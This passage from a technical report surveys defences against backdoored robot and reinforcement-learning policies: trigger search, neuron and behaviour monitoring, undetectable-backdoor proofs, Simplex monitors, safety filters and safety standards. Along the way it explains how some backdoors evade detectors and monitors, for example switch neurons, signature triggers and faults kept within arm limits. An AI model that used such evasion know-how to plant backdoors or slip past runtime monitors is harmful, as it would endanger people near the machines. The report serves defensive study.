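where D is the number of readings, γ is the discount factor and ε is the acceptable loss of return. For the Go1, with D = 48, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, this is 48 million observations before any constant factor, or 11 days of walking at 50 steps a second. People use far fewer in practice. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, used 12,000 steps when they applied the method to Atari games.

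They found that the projection barely affected normal play. But in *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that, without any trigger, it cut the average score from 445 to 212 in Breakout and from 722 to 282 in Space Invaders. The two papers used different episode lengths, which may explain part of the gap. A projection can also erase small details that matter, such as a ball a few pixels wide, so the result depends on how many directions the defender keeps. Vyas and colleagues also cite two later studies in which the method failed against more sophisticated triggers.

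### Recovering the trigger and retraining

BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024) try to work out what the trigger looks like and then train the policy to ignore it. The general procedure is:

1. Collect observations by running the suspect policy.
2. Search for a mask and a set of values that make the policy misbehave when added to those observations.
3. Decide whether the pattern's effect is too strong to be an ordinary weakness.
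4. Train the policy further with the pattern present and the correct reward, so that it learns to do its job anyway.

BIRD works in a clean environment. It needs the policy's weights and its value network, a second network that estimates future reward during training and that exported policies usually omit. BIRD also restrains the neurons that seem most involved in the backdoor. SHINE doesn't need clean data, but it has to observe complete episodes in an environment where the trigger may appear. It uses these episodes to identify the steps and the parts of the observation that best explain the failures.

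Both methods worked well against TrojDRL, which plants its backdoor during training, but failed against InfrectroRL, which edits the weights after training. The table gives the average scores that Vyas and colleagues measured after applying each defence. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

| Game | TrojDRL after SHINE | InfrectroRL after SHINE | TrojDRL after BIRD | InfrectroRL after BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
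| Pong | 20.9 | −20.4 | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | 330 | 5.0 | 275 | 16.9 |
| Space Invaders | 545 | 190 | 548 | 263.5 |

An untampered policy scores about 600 on Space Invaders, so the defences may have helped a little there. On Pong, the tampered policy still lost almost every point.

Vyas and colleagues blame the defences' focus on finding triggers in the observations. That can't be the whole explanation, because TrojDRL's trigger is also in the observations. A more likely cause is the way InfrectroRL's switch works. A search for the trigger usually starts from an ordinary observation and makes small changes that move the output in the desired direction. While the switch neuron is off, small changes have no effect on it, so the search can't use them to locate the trigger. Retraining with a slightly wrong pattern also leaves the switch off, so the retraining doesn't change it. TrojDRL's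 backdoor develops gradually across many neurons, which probably makes its trigger easier to find through small changes. Vyas and colleagues did not test either explanation.

A defender who knew about InfrectroRL could do much better than a blind search. Since its trigger uses only extreme values, the defender could randomly set every input to its highest or lowest value. A ten-input trigger would then appear by chance about once in 1,024 tries, and the policy would choose the same action regardless of the other inputs, which should stand out. This defence rests on a calculation and has not been tested, and an attacker could respond by building a trigger that requires intermediate values.

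The evidence for SHINE is also mixed. Chen et al. used its official code and corresponded with its lead developer, but could not reproduce the published Atari results. Vyas et al. and Yu et al. both got good results against TrojDRL, so the method probably works but is sensitive to its settings. SHINE was also slower than BIRD in Yu et al.'s tests, taking 6.75 hours compared with 1.32, including the time to evaluate the repaired policies.

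### Reading the network's neurons

In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024), Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis proposed looking inside the network for signs of a trigger. They record the outputs of the policy's neurons during clean runs and train a small classifier to recognise their normal range. During operation, the classifier raises an alarm when the neurons produce an unusual pattern. The idea is that even a trigger that blends into the scene has to change something inside the network to change the action.

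The defender needs the policy's weights and some clean runs, but not a reward signal. The experiments covered only Breakout. Vyas and colleagues recommend this approach as a more promising way to find backdoors, although they did not test it on InfrectroRL.

Monitoring for neurons that turn on for the first time should work well against InfrectroRL, because its switch neurons stay off in ordinary use. The defender could also delete the switch by removing every neuron that stays silent throughout the clean runs. But healthy networks contain silent neurons too, and some may respond only to rare events, such as a stumble, so the defender would have to test the policy again afterwards. An attacker who expected these defenses could try to evade them by making the switch turn on occasionally in harmless situations.

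Another method is to train a classifier on a large collection of clean and backdoored policies, then use it to judge whether a new policy is backdoored. Vyas and colleagues consider this impractical because it requires so much training. An integrator would also need backdoored examples that resemble the attack they are worried about.

### Watching for changes in the policy's choices

BehaviorGuard ignores the trigger and looks at how the policy distributes its probability among the available actions. It first records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each action's probability during clean runs. At each later step, it compares the current probabilities p with these values:

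$$\text{drift}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k\left(\frac{p_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

If a policy normally gives "left" a probability of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and then gives it 0.9, that action adds 18 to the score. To judge a whole run, BehaviorGuard combines the average drift with the share of steps whose drift is rare in clean runs. It raises an alarm when the result exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs, so about 5% of clean runs also trigger it.

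BehaviorGuard can also intervene. If the drift exceeds its threshold for five steps in a row, the software has a 50% chance of replacing the policy's action with the most common action at that point in the clean runs. Since 5% of clean steps exceed the threshold, five in a row would occur by chance about once in 3.2 million steps if steps were independent. Consecutive observations on a robot are very similar, so the real rate would be higher.

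Yu and colleagues tested BehaviorGuard on four Atari games and several multi-agent tasks. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the detector scores a random triggered case higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was above 0.90 on all four Atari games. In three competitive games between simulated bodies, it was 0.96 to 0.98, and the detector caught 88% to 92% of triggered episodes with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Without an extra measure of how abruptly the drift pattern changes, the detector caught only 45% to 52%.

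The intervention restored most or all of the lost performance. With the trigger present, the Breakout score rose from 33 to 518, above the original 445. The intervention also did better than BIRD and SHINE against an attack that keeps its altered rewards within the normal range, and against a patch that moves around the four corners of the image over four frames.

The scores above the original suggest that the recorded actions play these games well. They depend on the step number, not the current situation, which may be good enough in a repetitive game. On a walking robot, replacing an action with the one most common at step 400 of earlier runs could cause a fall. Yu and colleagues leave extending their drift limit to continuous actions for future work.

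Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor shifts a policy's choices even when no trigger is present. An integrator who has only the suspect policy would have to take the clean baseline from that policy, so any permanent shift would look normal. The integrator could then detect the backdoor only when the trigger takes effect.

BehaviorGuard should add little delay. Running 1,000 Atari episodes took 16.22 minutes with it and 13.75 without it. Calibration beforehand took another 18.81 minutes. Each episode had at most 2,000 steps, so BehaviorGuard added an average of at least 0.07 milliseconds per step. Even ten times that would fit easily into the Go1's 20-millisecond control step, though these tests ran on a powerful desktop graphics card.

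### Measuring unfamiliar behaviour

PolicyGuard, described by Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, asks how far the policy's current behaviour is from anything in its clean runs. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a measure of uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near the data the model has learned from and grows with distance from it. In the simplest case, with one stored example and no noise, the uncertainty at distance d is

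$$1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$$

where ℓ sets how quickly the example loses its relevance. At half of ℓ, the uncertainty is 0.22. At twice ℓ, it is 0.98.

To use PolicyGuard, the defender collects 20,000 clean episodes of up to 200 steps and trains a model to predict each episode's final reward from its observations and actions. The model needs a complete episode, but during operation only part of the episode has happened. PolicyGuard therefore attaches endings from recorded episodes to the current history, calculates the uncertainty of the current step in each version, and averages the middle half of the results. A high average suggests that a backdoor is active.

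PolicyGuard's average AUC was 0.856 on three Atari games with patch triggers and 0.859 on four two-player games in which the opponent's movements were the trigger. Another method, STRIP, scored higher on Atari (0.900), but it needs the policy's action probabilities, while PolicyGuard needs only the observations and chosen actions.

Guo and Huang also tested backdoors written as an if-statement that hands control to a second, malicious policy. PolicyGuard's AUC stayed at 0.868 and 0.878, while STRIP and the methods that search for a trigger fell to about 0.5. This matters when a controller arrives as a closed program, because the integrator can't check whether it contains one network or two.

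Against Q-Incept, PolicyGuard detected 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with false-alarm rates of about 10%. On a robot that acts 50 times a second, that rate would produce about five false alarms a second. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about one every 20 seconds if the errors were independent, which is still far too often for a robot that stops at each alarm.

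Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard against attackers who knew the defence. In two of the two-player games, the attacker adjusted the backdoor's actions until PolicyGuard's uncertainty about them was as low as for normal actions. The policy learned this backdoor only when more than 40% of the training episodes contained the attack, and its normal performance then dropped and the uncertainty rose again. In Breakout, the attacker designed a patch to minimise the uncertainty, but PolicyGuard's AUC was still 0.837 after the defender refitted the model. These results are encouraging, although other attackers might find better strategies.

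Guo and Huang's proof that triggered steps have higher uncertainty adds little to this evidence. It assumes that these steps lie farther from the clean data than ordinary steps do, and an attacker would try to make that assumption false.

PolicyGuard raises an alarm but does not correct the action. Its delay per step is about 9% lower than SHINE's and slightly higher than STRIP's. Its accuracy fell markedly when random noise in the observations exceeded a magnitude of 0.2, so an integrator would need to test it with real sensors. Collecting the clean episodes on a real robot at 50 steps a second would take up to 22 hours of operation, plus time for resets.

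### Searching for the trigger in a simulator

Plan2Cleanse looks for triggers before the policy goes into use. It treats the attacker as a player in a game and searches for the moves that hurt the policy most:

1. Start from a state in the simulator and try a possible attacker action.
2. Simulate the policy's response and score the action by how much reward the policy loses.
3. Build longer sequences from the most damaging actions. Some new actions are random, and others are close to the best one found so far.
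4. Replay the worst sequences to confirm that they reliably cause the failure.

This needs a simulator and either a reward or a rule that defines failure, such as "the robot fell". It doesn't need weights or training data.

Chen and colleagues measured the share of 500 search runs that found a valid trigger within 1,000 episodes. They compared Plan2Cleanse with PolicyCleanse, an earlier method that trains an opponent to find triggers. In the wireless-network tests, the backdoors varied in how reliably they responded to their triggers.

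| Simulated task | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged runner | 94.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| Humanoid runner | 99.7% | 60.9% | 3.0% |
| Wireless network, highly responsive backdoor | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Wireless network, moderately responsive | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Wireless network, rarely responsive | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

The search reported no triggers in the clean policies. If it did find a short sequence of moves that knocked over a robot running a clean policy, the integrator would still want to know about it.

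The method works best when partial progress towards the trigger already lowers the reward. A backdoor that switches on all at once, like InfrectroRL's, gives no such signal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers, and their main experiments do not test the method against an attacker who designs a trigger to defeat it.

The Atari version instead covers one square of the image at a time and records which square, when covered, changes the policy's action. This method can locate a trigger only in images that already contain it, so it would not help an integrator whose test images are all clean.

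Plan2Cleanse can also protect a policy during operation. When an opponent's action resembles part of a known trigger, the software simulates several alternative responses and chooses the best. This raised the humanoid's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. In the wireless simulator, each correction required about 50 simulated steps and took 26.1 milliseconds on average, longer than the Go1's 20-millisecond control step. Each correction for the humanoid required about 2,000 simulated steps. At the same speed, that would take roughly one second, long enough for a robot to fall.

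### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. Both of their main results rest on standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve.

An attacker can hide a backdoor from testers who can only query the model by adding a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature. If it does, the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Testers would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ, so no realistic number of tests will reveal the backdoor. However, someone who inspected the network might notice the added component. The method works on any classifier, a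 model that sorts inputs into categories.

The other result holds even against testers who have the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. In these models, the first layer has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker draws the random weights from a distribution that favours a secret direction. Telling these weights from untampered ones without knowing that direction is as hard as continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe to be intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights. Neither proof covers a policy whose layers are all trained, such as the Go1's or a VLA.

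The theorem rules out a test that can certify whether any given model is clean, but it does not imply that the backdoors in this report are undetectable. A published detection rate always refers to the particular attacks tested.

It also leaves room for defences that never ask whether a backdoor exists. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan show that a defender can sometimes remove the effect of an undetectable backdoor. Suppose the correct output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the model h computes it correctly almost everywhere. To get the output for a suspicious input x, the defender adds a large random vector r and calculates

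$$h(x+r)-h(r)$$

For a weighted sum, h(x + r) − h(r) equals the correct output for x. If the weights are 2 and −1, x is (1, 3) and r is (4, 2), then h(x + r) is 5 and h(r) is 6. The difference is −1, which is correct even if h(x) returns 100. The model receives only two random-looking inputs, neither of which is likely to contain the trigger. Repeating this with different values of r and taking the median protects against the occasional wrong answer.

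The proof relies on the correct answers having a simple, known structure, which the right joint targets for a walking robot lack. A random vector of 48 readings also may not describe any possible state of the robot. Nobody has extended the guarantee to such policies. Projecting observations onto a safe subspace follows the same general idea but gives weaker assurance. Limiting the actions a policy may take, which the next section covers, also works without detecting a backdoor.

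### What an integrator could run today

None of the methods needs the policy's original training data. Most need runs without the trigger, which an integrator can usually collect in its own simulator or test hall. The table shows what else they require.

| Method | Access to the policy | Runs or simulator | Reward or failure rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Inputs and outputs | Clean runs | No |
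| BIRD | Weights and value network | Clean environment | Yes |
| SHINE | Weights | Episodes that may contain the trigger | Yes |
| Neuron monitoring | Weights | Clean runs | No |
| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities | Clean runs | No |
| PolicyGuard | Observations and actions | 20,000 clean episodes | Yes |
| Plan2Cleanse | Inputs and outputs | Simulator | Yes |

An integrator with no reward signal can therefore use only projection, neuron monitoring and BehaviorGuard. For a walking policy like the Go1's, neuron monitoring looks like the best starting point. It doesn't change the inputs, it works with continuous actions, and the policy is small enough to leave plenty of time for the check. At first, the integrator should only log the alarms, because the false-alarm rate on its own robot is unknown.

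Most integrators can search a policy for backdoors without its original reward. They can define a fall, a collision or a dropped object as a failure, which is enough for a search like Plan2Cleanse's. Running the search in simulation before release takes computer time but does not slow the robot. PolicyGuard would need a score for each complete episode, which an integrator could also define.

No published work appears to test any of these methods on a physical robot. The experiments used fairly small networks in games and simulations, so they offer little guidance for a VLA with seven billion parameters. Of the three methods from 2026, only PolicyGuard was published with tests against attackers who had studied the defence. An alarm from one of these tools is a good reason to withdraw a policy and investigate, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the policy is clean.

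## Limiting what an untrusted policy can make the machine do

No test can show that a policy is free of backdoors, so an integrator can assume the policy may output any action and restrict which ones the machine carries out. A separate monitor checks each action before it reaches the motors. The check works the same way whether a bad action comes from tampered weights, a patch in front of the camera or an accidental training failure, as long as the cause hasn't also affected the monitor.

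### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is called Simplex. The policy does the robot's job but has no guarantee of safety. A much simpler fallback controller does something engineers can verify, such as braking. A monitor decides which of the two controls the motors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback only has to keep the machine safe or return it to safety.

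Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain why the monitor has to look ahead. A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour hasn't broken any rule yet, but no brake can save it. The monitor therefore has to keep the machine in the safe set, which contains only the states from which the fallback can still prevent an accident. In each control cycle:

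1. The monitor reads the sensors and estimates the machine's current state.
2. The policy requests an action.
3. The monitor predicts the state that this action would lead to.
4. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the monitor sends the policy's action to the motors.
5. If it isn't, the monitor sends the fallback's action.

A machine that starts in the safe set stays there, because the monitor checks every action it accepts from the policy and the fallback keeps the machine in the safe set by definition. This proof doesn't depend on how the policy works, so it covers a backdoored policy as well as a clean one, and the integrator doesn't have to repeat it after installing a new policy. It does depend on accurate sensors and an accurate prediction.

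Engineers can compute the safe set in advance, but this is often impractical for a machine with many joints, and the computed set may be much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback in every cycle and check that it ends in a safe state, though Hobbs and colleagues note that the simulation becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

Aviation has a standard for this design, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which was written with drones in mind. It sets requirements for an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. ASTM allows the untrusted part to be a purchased component whose source code is unavailable. An integrator using a downloaded policy is in a similar position.

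The best-known aircraft example is the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which protects against a human pilot's mistakes rather than a network's. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and carries out the manoeuvre if that path comes too close to the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

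### A stopping-distance monitor

Suppose a mobile robot drives at speed v, takes time τ to react and can brake at a rate a. The distance it needs to stop is

$$d=v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A machine moving at 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², travels 0.1 × 2 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.2 metres before it stops. The monitor must therefore start braking before an obstacle is nearer than 1.2 metres, whatever command the policy outputs.

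Real sensors and computers need a larger margin. Each row in the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Added assumption | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Exact sensors, 0.1 s reaction time | 1.20 m |
| True speed up to 0.1 m/s above the measured speed | 1.31 m |
| Extra delay of up to 0.05 s | 1.42 m |
| Obstacle up to 0.1 m nearer than measured | 1.52 m |
| The obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s | 3.32 m |

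The formula also assumes that the robot holds its speed while the monitor reacts, but a malicious policy could make it accelerate. If the robot can speed up at 2 m/s², it goes from 2 to 2.2 m/s in 0.1 seconds, and the basic distance rises from 1.2 to 1.42 metres. Limiting the speed to 2 m/s in the motor controller would prevent this.

A robot that needs more than three metres of clear floor in front of it is of little use in a busy corridor. Driving more slowly shortens this distance considerably, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 0.5 m/s, the distance in the last row falls from 3.32 metres to 0.96 metres.

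The margin can't grow indefinitely, because people switch off a monitor that intervenes too often. Hobbs and colleagues describe a study in which an F-16 pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The system's designers had asked test pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, they decided that the system should act only in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible.

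### Safety filters

A Simplex monitor either accepts an action or replaces it completely. A safety filter changes the action as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function h, a number that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The filter solves

$$\min_u \lVert u-u_{\text{des}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha h(x)$$

where u_des is the policy's requested action, u is the action sent to the motors, x is the machine's state and ḣ is the rate at which h changes. In words, the safety margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what remains of it. At the limit h is zero, so the margin may not shrink at all and the machine can't cross.

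For the mobile robot, let h be the distance to the obstacle minus a clearance of 0.5 metres, and let α be 1 per second. The condition then limits the approach speed to h metres per second. At 1.5 metres from the obstacle, h is 1, so the filter reduces a request for 2 m/s to 1 m/s and leaves a request for 0.8 m/s unchanged. The filter doesn't restrict movement away from the obstacle.

With α = 1, the robot never has to brake harder than 2 m/s², its maximum, although a real design would also have to allow for reaction time. With α = 2, the filter would let the robot keep driving at 2 m/s until it had to brake at 4 m/s², and it would overrun the limit. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, found that the guarantees of humanoid safety filters fail when parameters such as α don't suit the task, or when no safe action exists.

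Engineers disagree about which design causes chatter, or rapid back-and-forth changes in the commands. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with switching between controllers and recommend filters as a remedy. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, say that filters introduce chatter and that Simplex's weakness is being too restrictive. Chatter probably depends on the implementation, so an integrator should check for it with either design.

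### Results with learned policies

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested Simplex on a small wheeled rover and on a pole that a motorised arm has to keep upright. For the pole, they calculated an index that is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback can certainly recover. The monitor checks this index every 2 milliseconds and also checks that the network's outputs arrive on time. It switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 and, to prevent rapid switching, returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1. When the researchers pushed the pole hard, the network began to lose control, and the fallback restored the balance.

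However, this monitor checks the pole's current state without predicting the effect of the next action. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that one wrong command could in theory push the pole past the point of recovery. They left out the prediction to save computing time and because no command did this in their tests. That is reasonable for a benign network, but a malicious one could output such a command deliberately.

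Jäger and colleagues report that their Simplex design kept mobile robots safe when the team deliberately introduced faults. It also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures for a safety filter. The policy was π0.5, the pretrained VLA described earlier, with its weights unchanged. A vision system locates an object that the arm shouldn't touch, such as a glass, and encloses it in an ellipsoid. The filter encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five more ellipsoids and adjusts each command to keep them clear of the object's ellipsoid.

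| Measure | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: hazard disturbed by more than 1 mm | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Simulation: arm or gripper touched the hazard | 53.9% | 13.2% |
| Simulation: task completed | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Simulation: task completed, hazard undisturbed | 29.4% | 50.4% |
| Physical arm: hazard touched | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Physical arm: task completed | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

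The filter prevented most contacts and only slightly reduced the number of completed tasks. It changed about a quarter of the commands and nearly always ran in 2.2 milliseconds or less.

Some of the remaining collisions came from errors in locating the hazard. In the test where the hazard moved furthest, the arm disturbed it in 22.4% of episodes with the normal vision system and in 18.4% when the filter received exact positions. In a separate test with stationary hazards, misplacing the ellipsoid by 50 millimetres reduced the filter's benefit by about a quarter.

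A filter that covers the whole arm can also leave some collisions. In one set of simulated tasks, the filter in *VLPSA* (2026) nearly doubled the share completed safely, although fewer tasks succeeded overall. Some tasks failed because the VLA kept trying to pick up an object that the filter wouldn't let it touch. *VLPSA* attributes part of the remaining contact to the simulator, whose collision shapes can extend beyond the visible objects. But 41% of the collisions recorded with the filter involved real overlap between objects, compared with 89% without it.

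The collision rates come from policies that hit things by accident, so they don't predict how well the filters would contain a backdoored policy. An attacker would look for gaps in the filters, and Agarwal's filter doesn't guard the elbow or upper arm. If it can't find a safe command, it carries out the policy's original one, which is the wrong default for an untrusted policy. A stop or another tested fallback would be safer in most cases. There appears to be no published test of a barrier filter around a backdoored robot policy.

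### Shared sensors and computers

A monitor can act only on what it measures. If a false signal makes an obstacle 1 metre away appear to be 3 metres away, the stopping-distance monitor lets the robot keep driving. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns radio networks, argues that existing guarantees assume the monitor's errors are zero or random, and that an attacker's false signals are neither.

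The risk that one attack misleads both the monitor and the policy is greatest when they use the same sensor. On Agarwal's physical arm, one external camera supplied images to both the policy and the filter, so an attack on that camera might affect both. The filter also relied on another AI model to name the hazard. In 6 of 624 simulated episodes, that model gave the wrong name, so the filter guarded a different object.

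*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that depends even more on the policy. The filter uses the policy's attention, an internal signal of which parts of the image matter most, to identify the object the robot is going to pick up, then removes that object from the list of obstacles. This is convenient when the policy is trustworthy, but a backdoored policy might be able to remove protection from an object by attending to it.

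Similar problems arise when a world model checks the policy's actions. Liu and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong prediction can make an unsafe action appear certified. A monitor using one of the world models Riaño and colleagues poisoned would probably approve the attacker's chosen action.

Independent sensors can make the monitor harder to deceive. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, because identical copies tend to fail together. On the rover built by Nesti and colleagues, the monitor uses lidar and only the network uses the camera, so a patch that misleads the camera does not affect the monitor's distance readings. If the monitor has two independent distance sensors, it can act on the shorter reading. An attacker then has to deceive both sensors to hide an obstacle, but can still stop the robot by deceiving one.

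The monitor also needs protection from an intruder who has root access to the policy's computer. Nesti and colleagues run the network and the monitor in separate virtual machines on one processor, and a small program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. Only the monitor's virtual machine can control the motors. A separate safety computer would give stronger isolation but would add weight, cost and power consumption.

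Either way, the motor controller must accept commands only from the monitor. Otherwise an intruder could bypass the monitor by sending joint targets straight to the controller, as in the earlier ROS 2 example.

### When the fallback is dangerous

Stopping is nearly always safe for a slow wheeled robot on a flat floor. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, so its fallback may be to circle. A car that stops in a fast lane avoids the obstacle ahead but may be hit from behind. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is safer, but the monitor must know where the shoulder is and whether it is free.

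A humanoid will probably fall if it locks its joints or loses power in mid-stride. Its fallback controller has to keep it balanced while it takes another step or lowers itself to the ground, and is much harder to verify than a brake. Bao and colleagues note that a humanoid may fall during recovery.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a way to use a fallback that engineers can't fully verify. The monitor simulates the fallback's proposed manoeuvre and accepts the policy's next action only if the simulation ends safely. If the fallback can't find a new manoeuvre, the machine carries out the last one that passed the simulation. For a humanoid, the reality gap described earlier would make such a simulation less reliable.

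Machines can also have several fallbacks. A collision-avoidance system for military jets considers nine manoeuvres, and one common approach is to wait until only one safe manoeuvre remains before using it. This suits a system that should interfere with the pilot as little as possible. An integrator who doesn't trust the policy might prefer to act while several safe manoeuvres remain.

An attacker may want to trigger the fallback. If a backdoored policy kept driving a delivery robot towards obstacles, the monitor would stop the robot again and again, perhaps in the middle of a road. This would prevent every collision but still leave the robot in danger. The fallback should therefore take the robot's location into account, and repeated interventions should alert a person.

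### Harm within the permitted limits

A monitor that checks only distances, speeds and forces can't detect whether the robot is doing the right task. It would allow a robot to hand a patient the wrong medicine if the arm's movements stayed within the set limits.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, demonstrated this kind of harm on two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm. They altered five of the recorded demonstrations used to train each policy. When ordinary workshop objects appeared as triggers, the arms dropped a screw or a reel of solder wire while lifting it. The researchers kept these movements within the arms' limits on position, speed, torque and force so that the arms' protective stops wouldn't interrupt them. Across two tasks on both arms, the attack worked in 36 of 40 trials, and the robots completed 37 of 40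 trials when the trigger was absent.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack bypasses conventional safety filters, although they didn't test any. This is plausible for filters that enforce only physical limits. A filter could still limit the harm, for example by stopping the arm from lifting anything over a person.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most vehicle monitors check for collisions and for leaving the road, but not for whether a command would prevent the vehicle from completing its journey. A car could pass those checks while driving into a restricted area or using up its battery far from a charger. The framework therefore also checks whether the vehicle can still reach its required checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget.

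Robot arms need equivalent checks on the task. A barcode reader can confirm which medicine the gripper is holding, and a scale can detect a missing part. These checks are cheap and don't depend on the policy. But engineers have to think of each one in advance, so the checks work well for a packing station with twenty products and badly for a household robot that might pick up anything.

### Tasks that require contact

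Distance-based filters also don't suit tasks that require contact, because a robot that wipes a table, helps someone stand up or pushes a plug into a socket can't keep a minimum distance from what it touches. Agarwal excludes tasks that involve touching the hazard.

Some researchers train filters to follow safety rules written in ordinary language. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), such filters reduced collisions, but collision rates remained high on grabbing and wiping tasks when the filters worked from images. A learned filter is also another network to train and protect from tampering.

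Limits on speed and force are simpler. They make all contacts gentler but don't define which ones are allowed. The energy of an impact is ½mv², so slowing an arm with an effective moving mass of 5 kilograms from 1 m/s to 0.25 m/s reduces its energy from 2.5 joules to 0.16 joules.

A torque limit also restricts what a tampered settings file can do. In the earlier H1 example, an 80 newton-metre limit in the motor controller would have prevented most of the rise in knee torque from 60 to 120. But a humanoid may need high torque to recover from a stumble, so a limit low enough to protect bystanders could make it fall more often.

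Limits on speed and force belong in the motor controller's firmware or in a separate safety controller, rather than in a settings file that an attacker can edit along with the policy. They can't make every contact safe, because a robot holding a knife can injure someone even at low speed and with little force. The integrator can reduce that risk by restricting which tools the robot carries and keeping people out of reach while it uses them.

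## How functional-safety standards treat third-party weights

Before selling a robot or vehicle, a manufacturer often has to convince a safety assessor that faults in its electronics and software won't hurt anyone. Engineers call this functional safety. Assessors have long dealt with products that contain other companies' software, and they generally ask for four things:

1. requirements that state what the component must do and under which conditions
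2. evidence that its developer reviewed and tested it and kept control of changes
3. tests that qualify it for the new product, which may differ from the one it was made for
4. an agreement that divides the remaining safety work between supplier and buyer

IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, gives a buyer three ways to justify using existing software. The buyer can show that the supplier followed the standard from the start, but publishers of walking policies don't claim to have done so. The buyer can also use field records to show that the software has worked reliably in similar conditions, but model cards don't include such records. The third way is to assess software that wasn't developed to the standard and fill the gaps, which requires a specification, design documents and a list of known faults.

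Most functional-safety standards are voluntary unless a customer's contract or a regulator requires them. Publishers charge for most of the full texts, so public information about the newest standards comes largely from previews, scope statements and committee presentations.

### What ISO 26262 requires of bought-in software

ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or "QM" where ordinary quality management is enough. A fault that jerks the steering at motorway speed would probably get D, the strictest level. A driving policy that sets the steering angle would have to meet ASIL D too, unless another part of the car prevents the harm.

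The 2018 edition has several sets of rules that could apply to a downloaded policy.

| Rules in ISO 26262 | What the integrator needs | Problem with a downloaded policy |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed development | A signed agreement that divides the safety work with the supplier | The publisher has agreed to nothing |
| Qualified software component | A specification, and tests against it | The publisher rarely supplies a specification, and fine-tuning changes the component |
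| Safety element out of context | The supplier's assumptions about future use, and proof that the element is safe under them | Publishers describe the training task but set no safety requirements |
| Proven in use | Field records from the same component in comparable use | Publishers rarely have any |
| Confidence in software tools | An analysis of the errors a tool could cause and whether anyone would notice | The rules cover the simulator and training library, not the weights |

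The closest match to third-party weights is a safety element out of context, which is also developed without knowing the final product. A publisher could state, for example, that its walking policy assumes dry floors, a payload of up to 3 kilograms and commands of up to 1 m/s, and report a tested fall rate under those conditions. The integrator would then check each assumption against its own robot. Someone who gives a policy away has little reason to do this testing and documentation, though a supplier under contract could reasonably do it.

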